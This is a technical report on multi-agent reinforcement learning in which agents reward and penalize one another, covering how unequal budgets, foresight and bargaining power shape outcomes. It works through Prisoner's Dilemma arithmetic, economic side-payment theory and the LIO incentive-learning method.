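# Unequal budgets and unequal power among agents that reward and penalize one another

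## Peer incentives and the ways agents can be unequal

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, programs called agents learn by trial and error in an environment they share. Peer incentivization is a set-up in which these agents can add to or subtract from one another's rewards. An agent that changes another's reward to influence its behaviour is the giver, and the agent whose reward changes is the recipient. An agent can be both. The usual definition gives all agents the same means of influence. For example, *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) describes an approach in which "all agents can reward or penalize each other" to reach cooperation. This report examines what happens when those means differ because one agent can give larger rewards, impose larger penalties, or better predict how the other will learn.

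### What a learning agent maximizes

A reinforcement-learning agent receives an observation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy assigns a probability to each action given what it has observed. The agent learns by adjusting its policy so that its return, the sum of its rewards over time, rises on average. Later rewards usually count for less. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent as much as the same reward now.

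When several such agents share an environment, each agent's reward depends on what all of them do. The simplest case is a repeated game, in which the agents act at the same time in every round and receive payoffs from a fixed table. In Markov games, a richer class, actions also change a state, such as the agents' positions on a map.

The easiest way to train these agents is to make each one a naive learner, which improves its own reward and treats the others as part of a fixed environment. In the monograph *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) calls this treatment correct when the other agents' policies are frozen and incorrect when all the agents are changing at once. A naive learner therefore models its partners incorrectly for as long as they are learning, and a more far-sighted partner can take this error into account when planning.

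### Putting rewards in the agents' hands

Up to this point the reward has come from the environment alone. Lupu and Precup (2020), in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, dropped that assumption and split each agent's reward into a part from the environment and a part from its peers. For agent j at step t the total is

Rⱼ(t) = eⱼ(t) + Σ gᵢⱼ(t), with the sum running over every agent i other than j.

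Here eⱼ(t) is agent j's reward from the environment and gᵢⱼ(t) is the incentive agent i gives agent j, which is negative if it is a fine. An agent's total reward is its environment reward plus all the incentives it receives. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses this form for payments only. In its method, each payment comes from an incentive function, a learned rule that maps what the giver observes, including the other agents' actions, to the rewards it gives.

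The recipient then maximizes the discounted sum of R. A person who takes a bribe can still keep it apart from the merits of the case, but the learner in the equation receives only the total, so a reward of 1 from a peer moves its policy exactly as far as a reward of 1 from the environment. Whoever controls g therefore controls part of the objective the recipient learns to maximize.

### Where the idea came from

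Economists studied payments between players long before anyone used them with learning agents. Coase argued in 1960 that people whose actions affect one another will reach an efficient outcome by contract if property rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing. Guttman (from 1978) and Varian (1994), among others, later studied schemes in which players match one another's contributions to a public good. Jackson and Wilkie's *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (2000; journal version 2005) set up a more general model. Before a game begins, each player can make binding public offers of the form "if you do this, I will pay you so much", and everyone then plays the game with those payments included.

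Their players know every payoff in advance and can work out what an offer will do. Reinforcement learners start without that knowledge and adjust to an incentive only by receiving it, often over many episodes (complete runs of the game). This was the main change when the topic moved to reinforcement learning around 2020.

Lupu and Precup describe their 2020 work as the first, to their knowledge, on peer rewards in multi-agent reinforcement learning, but Yang and colleagues list a 2013 algorithm, Coco-Q, that learned in games with side payments. Coco-Q relied on a centralized calculation over both players' payoffs, and the new step in 2020 was to leave the payments to the agents themselves. Penalties followed in *Learning to penalize other learning agents*, from the 2021 Conference on Artificial Life, which *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (2026) cites among its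 forerunners.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Most of the arithmetic in later sections uses one game. Two prisoners each choose to cooperate by staying silent or defect by informing on the other. Payoffs are years in prison with a minus sign, so higher is better. The number before the comma is the payoff of the prisoner who chooses the row.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
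| **Defect** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Each prisoner does better by 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. Defecting yields 0 instead of −1 against a cooperator, and −2 instead of −3 against a defector. Yet if both defect, each gets −2, whereas each would get −1 if both cooperated. A game in which each agent gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate is a social dilemma. Altmann and colleagues, who use the same payoffs as their example, call the two pressures to defect greed (the gain from defecting on a cooperator) and fear (the loss from cooperating with a defector). The repeated game must also meet another condition, that two rounds of mutual cooperation are better for each agent than taking turns exploiting each other. These payoffs meet it, since each agent's total over two rounds is −2 with mutual cooperation and −3 with taking turns.

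The payoffs date back at least to *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), and Yang and colleagues reused them in their experiments. In a single round, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither agent gains by changing alone. If the game repeats endlessly, there are infinitely many other equilibria. An agent can, for instance, play tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other's last move. Cooperation can therefore arise without added incentives, and agents can already reward and punish each other through ordinary play. But an agent that punishes by defecting can't cooperate in the same round. A separate channel for incentives removes that constraint by letting an agent reward or penalize the other while choosing any move in the game.

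### The terms of a payment or a fine

A budget is the total a giver can spend on incentives over an episode or a whole interaction. An incentive cap is the largest reward or fine the giver can apply in one step. A giver with a budget of 100 and a cap of 0.5 can apply its maximum incentive for 200 steps, while one with a budget of 6 and a cap of 3 can apply a much stronger incentive, but only twice. Yang and colleagues set a cap of 3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma so that incentives could outweigh any cost of cooperating.

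It also matters whether the reward an agent gives comes out of its own. In a transfer, the giver's reward falls by the amount it hands over, so the agents' combined reward stays the same. A minted reward leaves the giver's own reward unchanged and adds to the combined total. Lupu and Precup tried rules of both kinds. Only a giver that transfers reward has a reason to stop when the incentive brings it less reward than it gives up.

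A penalty has two parameters, the fine that the penalized agent loses and the fee that the punisher gives up to impose it. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026) lets the two vary independently because they have different effects. The fee alone determines how far the punisher falls behind agents who never punish, while the fine directly affects the group's welfare. Nobody receives the fine in this model, so imposing a fine of 3 for a fee of 1 lowers the combined reward by 4, whereas a transfer of 3 would leave it unchanged.

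An agent's fallback is what it gets if it refuses an incentive or leaves. The surplus is the total gain over the agents' fallbacks that an incentive makes possible. Suppose that without any incentive both prisoners defect. Each has a fallback of −2, for a total of −4. Mutual cooperation gives them a total of −2, so the surplus is 2. Jackson and Wilkie illustrate the same idea with a bargain. If an action is worth x to one player and costs another a smaller amount y, any payment between y and x can support it. The surplus is x − y whichever payment they agree on.

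### Five ways to be unequal

Talk of a "more powerful" agent can refer to several different advantages, and an agent may have one without the others.

The most basic inequality is in who can give incentives at all. A diner can tip a waiter, but the waiter has no customary way to tip the diner. Jackson and Wilkie let every player make offers, and they note that common agency, an older family of economic models, amounts to a special case of theirs in which only players called "principals" can do so. Access can also change over time. Lupu and Precup note that agents in a simulated world may be able to reach only those within a certain range, so an agent's position determines whether it can give any incentives.

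Two agents with equal access can still differ in how much they can spend. For example, two housemates might each be free to pay the other to do the washing-up, but one has £5 a week to spare and the other has £500. This kind of inequality includes differences in both budgets and caps.

Agents can also differ in how much effect each unit they spend has. A £60 parking fine may permanently stop a student from parking on double yellow lines but leave a banker's habits unchanged, though issuing either ticket costs the council the same. The effect depends partly on the mechanism, since one punisher may impose a fine of 3 for a fee of 1 while another imposes a fine of only 1 for the same fee. It also depends on the recipient, since an incentive of 1 is large beside payoffs of −1 and −2 but tiny beside payoffs in the hundreds. Altmann and colleagues criticize existing methods for relying on fixed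 incentive values that someone has to match to the scale of the environment's rewards. Even the claim that a transfer leaves the combined total unchanged assumes that giver and recipient value the gift equally, as Lupu and Precup acknowledge.

An agent may also have better foresight about how the other learns. A gym that offers a free first month is counting on new members forming a habit by the second, while the person signing up is looking at this month's price. Choosing actions or incentives for their effect on how another agent learns is called opponent shaping. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) states the idea compactly. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of two agents' policies, and let L₁ be agent 1's loss. A naive learner minimizes L₁(θ₁, θ₂), its loss against the other agent's current policy. A shaper minimizes L₁(θ₁, θ₂ − Δθ₂(θ₁)), its loss after the other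 agent has taken one naive learning step. That step, Δθ₂, depends on θ₁, so the shaper can choose its own policy partly for its effect on what the other agent learns.

This kind of foresight requires no money. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, an agent shapes the other's learning entirely through ordinary moves in the game. To do so, it needs the other agent's parameters or a model of them built from that agent's behaviour, so an agent that can observe more may become the better shaper for that reason alone.

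The last advantage is the ability to refuse or leave. A freelancer with a single client will probably sign a bad contract that one with four clients could turn down. In their method, Yang and colleagues assume that recipients cannot reject an incentive, and they leave selective acceptance for future work. But an agent that can decline every payment may still be unable to escape a punisher's fines, and its fallback is then whatever the punisher leaves it.

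Experiments often vary several of these inequalities at once. When Yang and colleagues pair one of their incentive-giving agents with an ordinary learner, only the incentive-giving agent can reward its partner, and only it accounts for how its partner learns. The two agents therefore differ in both access and foresight, and either difference could cause a lopsided outcome.

### Unequal payoffs are a separate matter

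None of the five concerns the payoffs of the underlying game. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, call a social dilemma asymmetric when the agents' payoffs differ for mutual cooperation, mutual defection, or either side of a one-sided defection. Their example keeps the table above for one prisoner and gives the other, who has a previous conviction, five more years in every outcome. The second prisoner gets −5 for defecting on a cooperator, −6 for mutual cooperation, −7 for mutual defection and −8 for cooperating with a defector, so even the best of these payoffs is worse than the first prisoner's worst.

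The two prisoners are still in the same position as far as incentives go, though. Defecting gains each of them exactly 1 whatever the other does, and the extra years give neither any new way to pay, fine, predict or leave. Demir and colleagues propose measuring each agent's rewards against its own range from worst to best, and on that scale the two prisoners' payoffs are identical. Two agents can also have identical payoffs while one of them holds all five advantages. The two kinds of inequality become linked if agents fund their incentives from what they earn in the game, because the agent with the lower payoffs then also has the smaller budget.

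## What it costs to change a co-player's choice, and who keeps the gain

Suppose that only one of the two prisoners can pay the other, and that both are fully rational and know all the payoffs, so neither has anything to learn. We can then use simple arithmetic to work out what a payment can buy and who profits from it. The examples with prison years below illustrate this arithmetic and are not experimental results.

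### One giver and one recipient

Before the round, the giver makes a binding offer to give the recipient an amount p if it cooperates. The recipient gains 1 by defecting whatever the giver does, so it cooperates once p is more than 1. The recipient's cooperation raises the giver's payoff by 2, from −2 to 0 if the giver defects and from −3 to −1 if the giver cooperates. Any p between 1 and 2 therefore leaves both better off than without a deal.

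The giver still defects, since no one rewards it for cooperating. It gets 0 − p and the recipient gets −3 + p, which add up to −3 whatever p is. Mutual defection totals −4, so the deal creates a surplus of 1, and p determines how much of it each agent gets.

| Arrangement | Giver | Recipient | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| Giver pays just over 1 | about −1 | about −2 | −3 |
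| Giver pays 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −3 |
| Giver pays just under 2 | about −2 | about −1 | −3 |
| Both can pay, and each offers just over 1 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

A giver that can name the price will choose one just over 1 and keep practically the whole surplus, leaving the recipient at its fallback of −2. Jackson and Wilkie reason the same way about a similar game, treating any payment above the minimum as a gratuitous transfer that makes no sense for the payer. But if the recipient could name its price and stick to it, it would ask for just under 2 and take nearly all the surplus, even though the giver still held all the money. In this example, the surplus goes to whoever sets the terms, which is a separate advantage from having the money.

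The upper limit of 2 holds only for transfers. *On Learning Stable Cooperation in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma with Paid Incentives*, by Sun, Pieroth and colleagues, uses the same prison years and points out that rewards that are minted rather than transferred can exceed what the resulting cooperation is worth to the giver.

Because of the lower limit of 1, a giver's budget matters only in whether it exceeds 1. A giver with a cap of 0.9 can't change the recipient's choice, because the recipient is still 0.1 better off defecting. A cap of 1.1 is enough to secure cooperation. In a single round between rational players, raising it to 1,000 changes neither the recipient's choice nor the size of the reward, since the giver has no reason to offer more than it must. This doesn't settle how long a giver must keep rewarding agents that learn. A fine of more than 1 for defecting would also change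 the recipient's choice, but at the recipient's expense.

### When both can pay

If both prisoners can pay, each can offer the other just over 1 for cooperating. Each then does better by cooperating, whatever the other does, so both cooperate, the payments cancel, and each ends at −1. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) opens with the same game, with 1 added to every payoff.

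The total is now −2, compared with −3 when only one prisoner could pay. The difference comes from the giver's own cooperation, which would lower its payoff by 1 and raise the other prisoner's by 2. When the other prisoner can't pay, it can't buy that cooperation, and half of the possible surplus of 2 is lost. The recipient bears all of this loss, getting −2 instead of −1, while the giver gets about −1 either way.

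Neither prisoner gains by withdrawing its offer. If one withdraws while the other's offer stands, the other prisoner goes back to defecting. The one that withdrew is then the recipient in a one-sided deal, and its payoff falls to about −2.

### Why binding offers can fail

This good outcome depends on the exact payoffs. In Jackson and Wilkie's model, all players announce their offers at the same time, with no limit on the amounts. Jackson and Wilkie find that these offers often fail to produce the efficient outcome, the one with the highest total payoff, even though contracts cost nothing. Each player makes the offers that most raise its own payoff, and these need not raise the total.

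Their main example is a public good, such as a street light, that two people can each help to fund. A contribution costs 5. The first is worth 4 to each person, and the second is worth another 3. If both contribute, each gets 4 + 3 − 5 = 2. If only one contributes, that person gets −1 and the other gets 4. If neither contributes, both get 0. Each person could offer to pay the other 2 for contributing. If both made that offer, it would be an equilibrium for both to contribute.

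But one person can do better if the other's offer of 2 stands. She promises slightly more than 1 for every contribution either of them makes. If she contributed, she would have to pay out on her own contribution too, so she prefers not to contribute. Her promise is still just enough to make the other person contribute alone. She ends with nearly 3 instead of 2, and the other person ends with almost nothing. Since each would like to do this to the other, the pair of matching offers is not stable.

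Jackson and Wilkie explain such failures by a player's "solo payoff", the most it could secure if it alone could make offers. With two players, an outcome can survive only if it gives each at least its solo payoff. In the public-good game, each player's solo payoff is 3 but the highest total is 4, so no outcome can give both players 3. The only equilibria are inefficient, and in them the players choose their offers at random.

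The solo payoff is what a one-sided giver earns. For the prisoners it is −1, which a giver gets by defecting and paying 1 for the other's cooperation. Mutual cooperation also gives each of them −1, so binding offers can still support it, but with no margin. If defecting on a cooperator earned 0.5 instead of 0, the solo payoffs would rise to −0.5 each, or −1 in total. Mutual cooperation would still total −2, so binding offers could no longer support it. Equal means therefore do not guarantee the efficient outcome. When a lone giver earns more than it would from mutual cooperation, it also prefers that the other side never acquire the means to pay. In the public-good game, for example, a lone giver gets nearly 3, but would get only 2 if both contributed.

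The gain can also be split unevenly when both sides are free to make offers. Jackson and Wilkie use Coase's example of a steel mill whose output harms a laundry, while the laundry's output has no effect on the mill. Here offers lead to the efficient outcome. The laundry pays the mill exactly the profit the mill loses by cutting production, so the mill ends up with the profit it would have made anyway and the laundry keeps the entire surplus. The mill could make offers too, but it has no reason to change what the laundry does.

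With three or more players, any outcome that leaves everyone at least as well off as some equilibrium of the original game becomes possible. This is because a player can now commit itself not to take an action by promising a large sum M to each of the others if it does. With two players, the other can cancel this commitment by promising M back, but with three, a player who wants to cancel it must promise back 2M while receiving only M. For the same reason, two players can use an uninvolved third party to hold a bond. Jackson and Wilkie add that the advantage of having more players would largely disappear if all but one of them could act as a coalition.

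### The smallest payment that works

The price of 1 for a prisoner's cooperation is an instance of a general formula. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011), in *K-Implementation*, a paper first published in 2004, study an outside party that can't change the rules of a game or fine anyone, but can promise payments that depend on what the players do. They assume only that no player chooses an action when another is at least as good in every case and better in some. The smallest amount that the outside party must actually pay to bring about an outcome z is

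k(z) = Σᵢ max over xᵢ of [Uᵢ(xᵢ, z₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(zᵢ, z₋ᵢ)].

Here Uᵢ is player i's payoff, zᵢ is its action in the desired outcome, z₋ᵢ is the other players' actions in that outcome, and xᵢ is any action player i might take. The bracket is what player i would gain by being the only one to depart from the outcome. The cost of an outcome is the sum of these gains over all players. Mutual cooperation between the prisoners costs 2, one-sided cooperation costs 1 and mutual defection costs nothing. An outside party would have to spend the 2 for mutual cooperation itself, whereas two prisoners who pay each other get it back.

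Players can also commit to sharing what they earn, without attaching payments to particular actions. In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) ask how much of its own reward each agent can keep if cooperation is to be the best choice for everyone, whatever the others do. In the simplest version, all agents hand over the same proportion, which for the two prisoners must be at least one third. Cooperating costs a prisoner 1 and benefits the other by 2. A prisoner that keeps two thirds of its own payoff and receives one third of the other's therefore loses 2/3 by cooperating and gains 2/3 back, and it would defect if it kept any more.

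In the general version, each agent can commit a different share to each of the others. Willis and colleagues find that the difficulty of a dilemma depends heavily on who affects whom. In some games the necessary transfers do not grow with the number of agents, while in others the members of a large group must give away almost everything they earn. They measure the smallest transfer that resolves the dilemma, not how much each agent could extract if it had more bargaining power than the rest.

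### Promises that never have to be paid

Under Monderer and Tennenholtz's formula, an outcome that is already an equilibrium costs nothing to bring about, because nobody gains by leaving it. This holds even when the game has other equilibria that the players might have chosen instead.

They illustrate this with two agents that each choose between a fast and a slow service provider. An agent alone on the fast one gets 6, and an agent alone on the slow one gets 4. If both choose the same provider, each gets half as much, which is 3 on the fast one or 2 on the slow one. An outside party promises to pay agent 1 10 if both choose fast, and to pay agent 2 10 if both choose slow. Agent 1 now does best by choosing fast whatever agent 2 does, and agent 2 does best by choosing slow whatever agent 1 does. They choose different providers, so neither condition for payment is met and the outside party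 pays nothing. It has also determined that agent 1 gets the 6, but only because the agents believed it could pay 10. A giver may therefore need reserves far larger than what it spends.

A player inside the game can use the same device against its co-player. Geffner and colleagues give the example of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Each driver gets 0 if both swerve and −10 if neither does. If only driver 1 swerves, driver 1 gets 1 and driver 2 gets 2. If only driver 2 swerves, driver 1 gets 2 and driver 2 gets 0. The total is highest, at 3, when only driver 1 swerves.

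Driver 1 now pledges 20 to driver 2 if driver 1 swerves while driver 2 goes straight. That outcome would leave driver 1 with −19, which is worse than the crash, so driver 1 will go straight no matter what. Driver 2 has to swerve and gets 0, while driver 1 gets 2 and never pays the 20. Any pledge above 11 would work, because a pledge of exactly 11 makes swerving as bad as the crash (1 − 11 = −10). A driver who could credibly pledge only 10 would gain nothing by it. A giver can therefore leave the intended recipient worse off by promising money it never pays.

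Jackson and Wilkie observe that a player can in effect refuse an offer by promising the same amount back under the same conditions. Driver 2 could do that here, but only if it has enough to pledge. In a game where only one side can make offers, the other side cannot refuse this way.

Even an offer that the giver does pay can leave its recipient worse off than before. In another of Geffner and colleagues' examples, two players each choose A or B. If both choose A, both get 0. If their choices differ, both get −2. If both choose B, player 1 gets 10 and player 2 gets −3. Without payments, rational players both choose A. Suppose player 1 promises to pay player 2 just over 1 if both choose B. Both choosing B is now an equilibrium, and it gives player 2 just over −2. Player 2 accepts this instead of the original 0 because, once player 1 plays B, sticking to A would give it −2. A giver that also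 acts in the game can thus lower what the recipient gets by refusing, and then pay just enough to beat that lower amount. Both choosing A remains an equilibrium, so player 2 would suffer this loss only if the players settled on B.

Geffner and colleagues' remedy is to let players add pledges only in small steps, each below a cap, and to continue only while everyone agrees. In the same game, player 1 can pledge 1 in each of six steps, after which both choose B, and player 1 gets 4 and player 2 gets 3. If either player departs from the plan, the pledging stops and both go back to choosing A and getting 0. No single step is large enough to make that threat ineffective. Geffner and colleagues prove that, apart from some degenerate cases, this procedure can reach any division of the highest total that is better for everyone than the original equilibrium. The proof doesn't determine which of these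 divisions the players will settle on, so player 1 could equally well end with more than 4 and player 2 with less than 3.

### Two givers and one recipient

A recipient is better off when givers compete to influence its choice. Suppose a recipient can go left or right and doesn't mind which. One giver values left at 3, another values right at 5, and each can offer to pay the recipient to go its way. Each giver's limit is its budget or the value it places on the action, whichever is smaller. The giver with the higher limit wins by offering slightly more than the other's limit.

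| Left giver's budget | Right giver's budget | Recipient goes | Price | Winner keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | right | just over 0 | about 5 |
| 1 | 10 | right | just over 1 | about 4 |
| 10 | 10 | right | just over 3 | about 2 |
| 10 | 1,000 | right | just over 3 | about 2 |
| 10 | 2 | left | just over 2 | about 1 |

The recipient gains from rivalry between the givers, not from one giver's wealth, because the losing giver's limit determines how much the winner must pay. When the right giver's budget rises from 10 to 1,000, the recipient gets nothing extra. When the left giver's budget rises from 0 to 10, the recipient's income rises from almost nothing to 3, although the left giver never pays it anything.

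The last row of the table shows how unequal budgets can reduce total value. Going right would be worth 5 and going left only 3, but the giver who wants the recipient to go right can spend at most 2 and is outbid. The recipient therefore goes left, and 2 of the possible value is lost.

This contest has the same result as a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the runner-up's bid. In *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*, Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2025) present that auction as a special case of a rule that charges each agent for the harm its participation does to the others. When both givers have a budget of 10, the price of 3 fits this rule, because it equals what the left giver loses when the recipient goes right. In this contest, however, the payment goes to the recipient, and the loser gets no compensation.

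Rivalry also gives the two givers a reason to make a deal. If the right giver pays the left giver 1.5 to stay out, it can win the recipient for almost nothing and keep about 3.5 instead of 2. The left giver gets 1.5 instead of 0, and the recipient loses the 3 it would have earned. Jackson and Wilkie discuss a related case with two paying principals and two agents who care only about what they are paid. Prat and Rustichini (1999) had earlier allowed contracts only between principals and agents, and found that the principals would choose their offers at random. Jackson and Wilkie find that once principals can also make promises to each other, and agents can too, the efficient outcome is possible with one principal receiving 3 and both agents receiving nothing.

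### The assumptions that decide the split

All of these results require offers to be binding. In a single round, a giver gains nothing by paying for cooperation it has already received. A rational recipient foresees this and defects, so a rich giver whose promises nobody believes has no more influence than one with no money. Jackson and Wilkie mention reputation, bonds and courts as ways to make promises binding. For Monderer and Tennenholtz, the outside party's only source of power is its reliability. The giver must also observe what the recipient did to know whether it owes anything.

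The order of moves mainly affects how the gain is divided. If either the giver or the recipient makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, the other gets about its fallback. Theory gives less definite answers when both can respond to each other's offers. Jackson and Wilkie argue that letting players make offers in turn would leave their conclusion about inefficiency largely intact, but they accept that timing affects who gets how much. *Alternate contracts for side payments*, however, finds that offers in turn allow more efficient outcomes of a certain type to survive than simultaneous offers do. Willis and colleagues note that it often isn't clear how much a side payment should be. They mention the Coco value, a proposed reference point for two players negotiating a fair price, but the stronger side is not obliged to accept it.

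The giver can leave the recipient with no more than its fallback only if it knows that fallback and how much the recipient gains by defecting. Suppose a giver that values cooperation at 2 knows only that the recipient's gain from defecting is either 1 or 1.4, with equal probability. An offer just over 1 succeeds half the time and earns the giver about 0.5 on average. An offer just over 1.4 always succeeds and earns about 0.6, so the giver makes the higher offer. A recipient whose gain from defecting is only 1 then receives 0.4 more than a better-informed giver would have offered. Private information therefore gives a recipient some bargaining power even when it has no money, no rival givers and no say over the price. The recipient loses that power if the giver learns to predict it more accurately.

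## Agents that learn to pay others, when only one side can

Payments take longer to work on a learning agent than on a rational one, because the learner responds only after receiving them. But a giver that understands how the recipient learns may be able to pay less.

Yang and colleagues illustrate the delay with Escape Room, a small game they designed. In the two-player version, an agent gets 10 for leaving through a door, which opens only if the other agent pulls a lever. An agent loses 1 for pulling the lever and gets 0 for staying put. An agent that learns only from its own rewards won't pull the lever to help the other, so neither agent leaves.

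Suppose one agent can also transfer 2 units of reward to the other. If the other agent receives 2 for pulling the lever, it gains 1 overall and will eventually learn to pull it. But ordinary reinforcement learning evaluates an action by the rewards that follow within the same episode. The giver loses 2 immediately, while its partner's behaviour may change only many episodes later, so the giver tends to learn not to give.

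Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), a method introduced in 2020, lets an agent that pays another calculate how its payments change what the recipient learns. The LIO paper contains the best-documented early cases of one agent paying another that can't pay in return.

### How LIO sets its payments

An LIO agent's policy chooses its moves in the game, and a second neural network, its incentive function, sets the rewards it gives other agents. Each reward lies between 0 and a cap, so the agent can reward others but can't penalize them.

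Any LIO agent can both give and receive, but the method is easier to follow with one giver and one recipient. Each round of learning has four steps.

1. The agents play an episode. At every step the recipient gets its environment reward plus a payment that depends on η, the adjustable parameters of the giver's incentive function.
2. The recipient updates its policy parameters from θ to θ̂ = θ + β Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | oₜ) Gₜ(η). Here π(aₜ | oₜ) is the probability that its policy gave to the action it took at step t, Gₜ(η) is its discounted reward from that step on, payments included, and β is its learning rate. The more reward follows an action, the more likely the update makes that action. This is the standard policy-gradient method, and the recipient can be an entirely ordinary learner.
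3. The agents play a fresh episode with the updated policies. The giver now sees how well it does against the recipient that its payments helped to train.
4. The giver adjusts η to increase J(η) − αL(η). J is its expected discounted environment reward in the fresh episode, L is the discounted sum of the payments it made in the original episode, and α is the cost coefficient, which sets how much those payments count against it.

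To carry out the last step, the giver needs to know how a small change in its payments would affect its own reward. The payments affect that reward only by changing the recipient's policy, so the chain rule splits the calculation into two factors:

∇J with respect to η = (how θ̂ changes with η) × (how J changes with θ̂).

The giver computes the first factor by differentiating the recipient's update in step 2, which depends on η through Gₜ, and estimates the second factor from the fresh episode. The giver raises the payment for pulling the lever if a slightly larger payment would have made the recipient more likely to pull it and the giver earns more when the recipient does.

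LIO is therefore a form of opponent shaping, but an LIO agent can influence others through the rewards it gives them, so it is free to choose the most profitable moves for itself.

The calculation also requires knowledge of the recipient. In the basic version, the giver knows the recipient's policy parameters and how they change with each update. Yang and colleagues also tested a version in which each agent estimates the other's policy from its observed actions and then simulates the update. The giver must still know what the recipient observes and what rewards it gets. Agents using this version solved Escape Room with two and three players, but learned more slowly.

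### When payments change a learner's choice

For the Prisoner's Dilemma, Yang and colleagues worked out the learning process exactly. Let q be the recipient's probability of cooperating, c the payment it receives for cooperating and d the payment it receives for defecting. Defecting earns the recipient 1 more than cooperating whatever the giver does, so the payments make cooperating better by c − d − 1. Each update changes q by

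κ(c − d − 1), where κ is a positive constant that depends on the learning rate and the discount factor.

The recipient moves towards cooperation only when c − d is greater than 1, where c is the payment for cooperating and d is the payment for defecting. A generous giver that pays 1.5 for cooperating and 1 for defecting still trains the recipient to defect, because the difference is only 0.5. If c and d start equal, the recipient also drifts towards defection until c exceeds d by more than 1. This threshold matches the minimum price in the single-round game, but the recipient now approaches cooperation gradually instead of switching at once.

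The recipient's cooperation is worth 2 to the giver whatever the giver does, so the giver's update always raises c and lowers d by the same amount. When two LIO agents play each other, both payment gaps eventually pass 1 and both agents learn to cooperate. The proof leaves out the cost of paying, so the giver keeps raising c even after the recipient has begun to cooperate, whereas a rational giver would stop once the gap was just above 1. In the experiments, payments are capped at 3.

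Yang and colleagues ran the game 20 times, each time for 60,000 episodes of five rounds. Two LIO agents reached a joint reward near −2 per round, which means both cooperated. When an LIO agent played an ordinary policy-gradient learner that couldn't give rewards, the ordinary learner cooperated, the LIO agent defected, and the joint reward was near −3.

Rational players would reach the same totals. The LIO agent's better foresight helps it train its partner but isn't needed to explain why it defects.

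The reported joint reward of −3 also doesn't show how the two agents shared the gain. The environment gives the LIO agent 0 and its partner −3, which add up to −3 before counting any payment. If the LIO agent paid just over 1, its partner ended near −2, about what it would have received if both had defected. If the LIO agent paid the full 3, its partner ended at 0, the same as the LIO agent.

### A recipient that ends up worse off than if it did nothing

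Yang and colleagues also built an asymmetric Escape Room in which one agent is always the giver. The giver loses reward at every step until the recipient pulls the lever, and the giver gets 10 when it goes through the door. The recipient loses 1 whenever it moves and can never earn a positive reward from the environment. Its fallback is to stay put and get 0.

They tried several kinds of giver.

| Giver | What happened |
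|---|---|
| Ordinary learner that can't pay | Recipient learned to stay put |
| Ordinary learner with a "pay" action | No cooperation |
| Opponent-shaping learner with a "pay" action | Cooperation in 2 of 20 runs |
| Learner that holds its behaviour fixed over many of the recipient's episodes, then checks the result | Joint reward improved, but much more slowly than with LIO |
| LIO agent | Joint reward near 9, the maximum |

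The comparison partly separates the ability to reward a partner from the ability to foresee how that partner will learn. An ordinary learner with a "pay" action could reward its partner but gained nothing from this ability. The patient learner in the fourth row got results without modeling its partner's learning, because it waited long enough to see the effects of its rewards. However, Yang and colleagues gave it an easier partner, a simple, fast learner chosen to keep the waiting times manageable, while the other givers faced a policy-gradient learner.

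The LIO agent's success came partly at the recipient's expense. The recipient's average reward was above the −1 it would get for pulling the lever without pay, but below the 0 it would get for doing nothing. A fully rational recipient would have done nothing.

Yang and colleagues attribute the loss to the recipient's habits. Early in training, the LIO agent pays enough to make pulling the lever worthwhile, and the recipient becomes likely to pull it. The recipient also explores less as training goes on, so it rarely tries staying put and may keep pulling the lever even when the LIO agent pays less than 1, or nothing.

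A simple model shows how slowly such a habit can wear off. Suppose the recipient has only two actions, pulling the lever or staying put, and pulls the lever with probability q. In the usual way of representing such a policy, the average learning update to its parameter is proportional to q(1 − q) × (payment − 1). When q is 0.5 and the payment is 2, this expression equals 0.25, and the recipient becomes more likely to pull the lever. When q is 0.95 and the payment stops, it equals about −0.05, so the habit wears off at only about a fifth of the rate at which it formed.

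In this model the habit eventually wears off, so the giver can't underpay forever. To hold q steady over a very long time, it would have to pay 1 on average, which would leave the recipient at about 0. But the recipient loses until the habit wears off, which can take many episodes.

Other results fit this account. In sample runs of the symmetric Escape Room, LIO agents sometimes paid nothing once their partner was used to pulling the lever. Yang and colleagues also found that agents can keep paying for the right actions if the recipients still explore enough that they might stop cooperating. A slightly unreliable recipient may therefore earn more than one that always cooperates.

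Another version of LIO judges its payments from the same episode in which it makes them, instead of waiting for a new one. In tests, this giver earned less and paid the recipient more than necessary. The recipient therefore gained from the giver's poorer predictions, just as a rational recipient gains when the giver doesn't know the smallest payment the recipient would accept.

### Equal agents can also end up with unequal shares

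In the original, symmetric Escape Room, every LIO agent has the same cap, the same foresight and the same chance to reach the door. Two agents earn close to the maximum joint reward of 9, with one pulling the lever while the other leaves through the door. Three agents, with two needed at the lever, earn close to the maximum of 8. LIO also solved a version with five players, three of them at the lever.

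The environment gives the two roles very different rewards. The table below shows how the 9 would be divided if the agent at the door paid out of its own reward.

| Payment | Agent at the door | Agent at the lever |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | −1 |
| 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 (the cap) | 8 | 1 |
| 5.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

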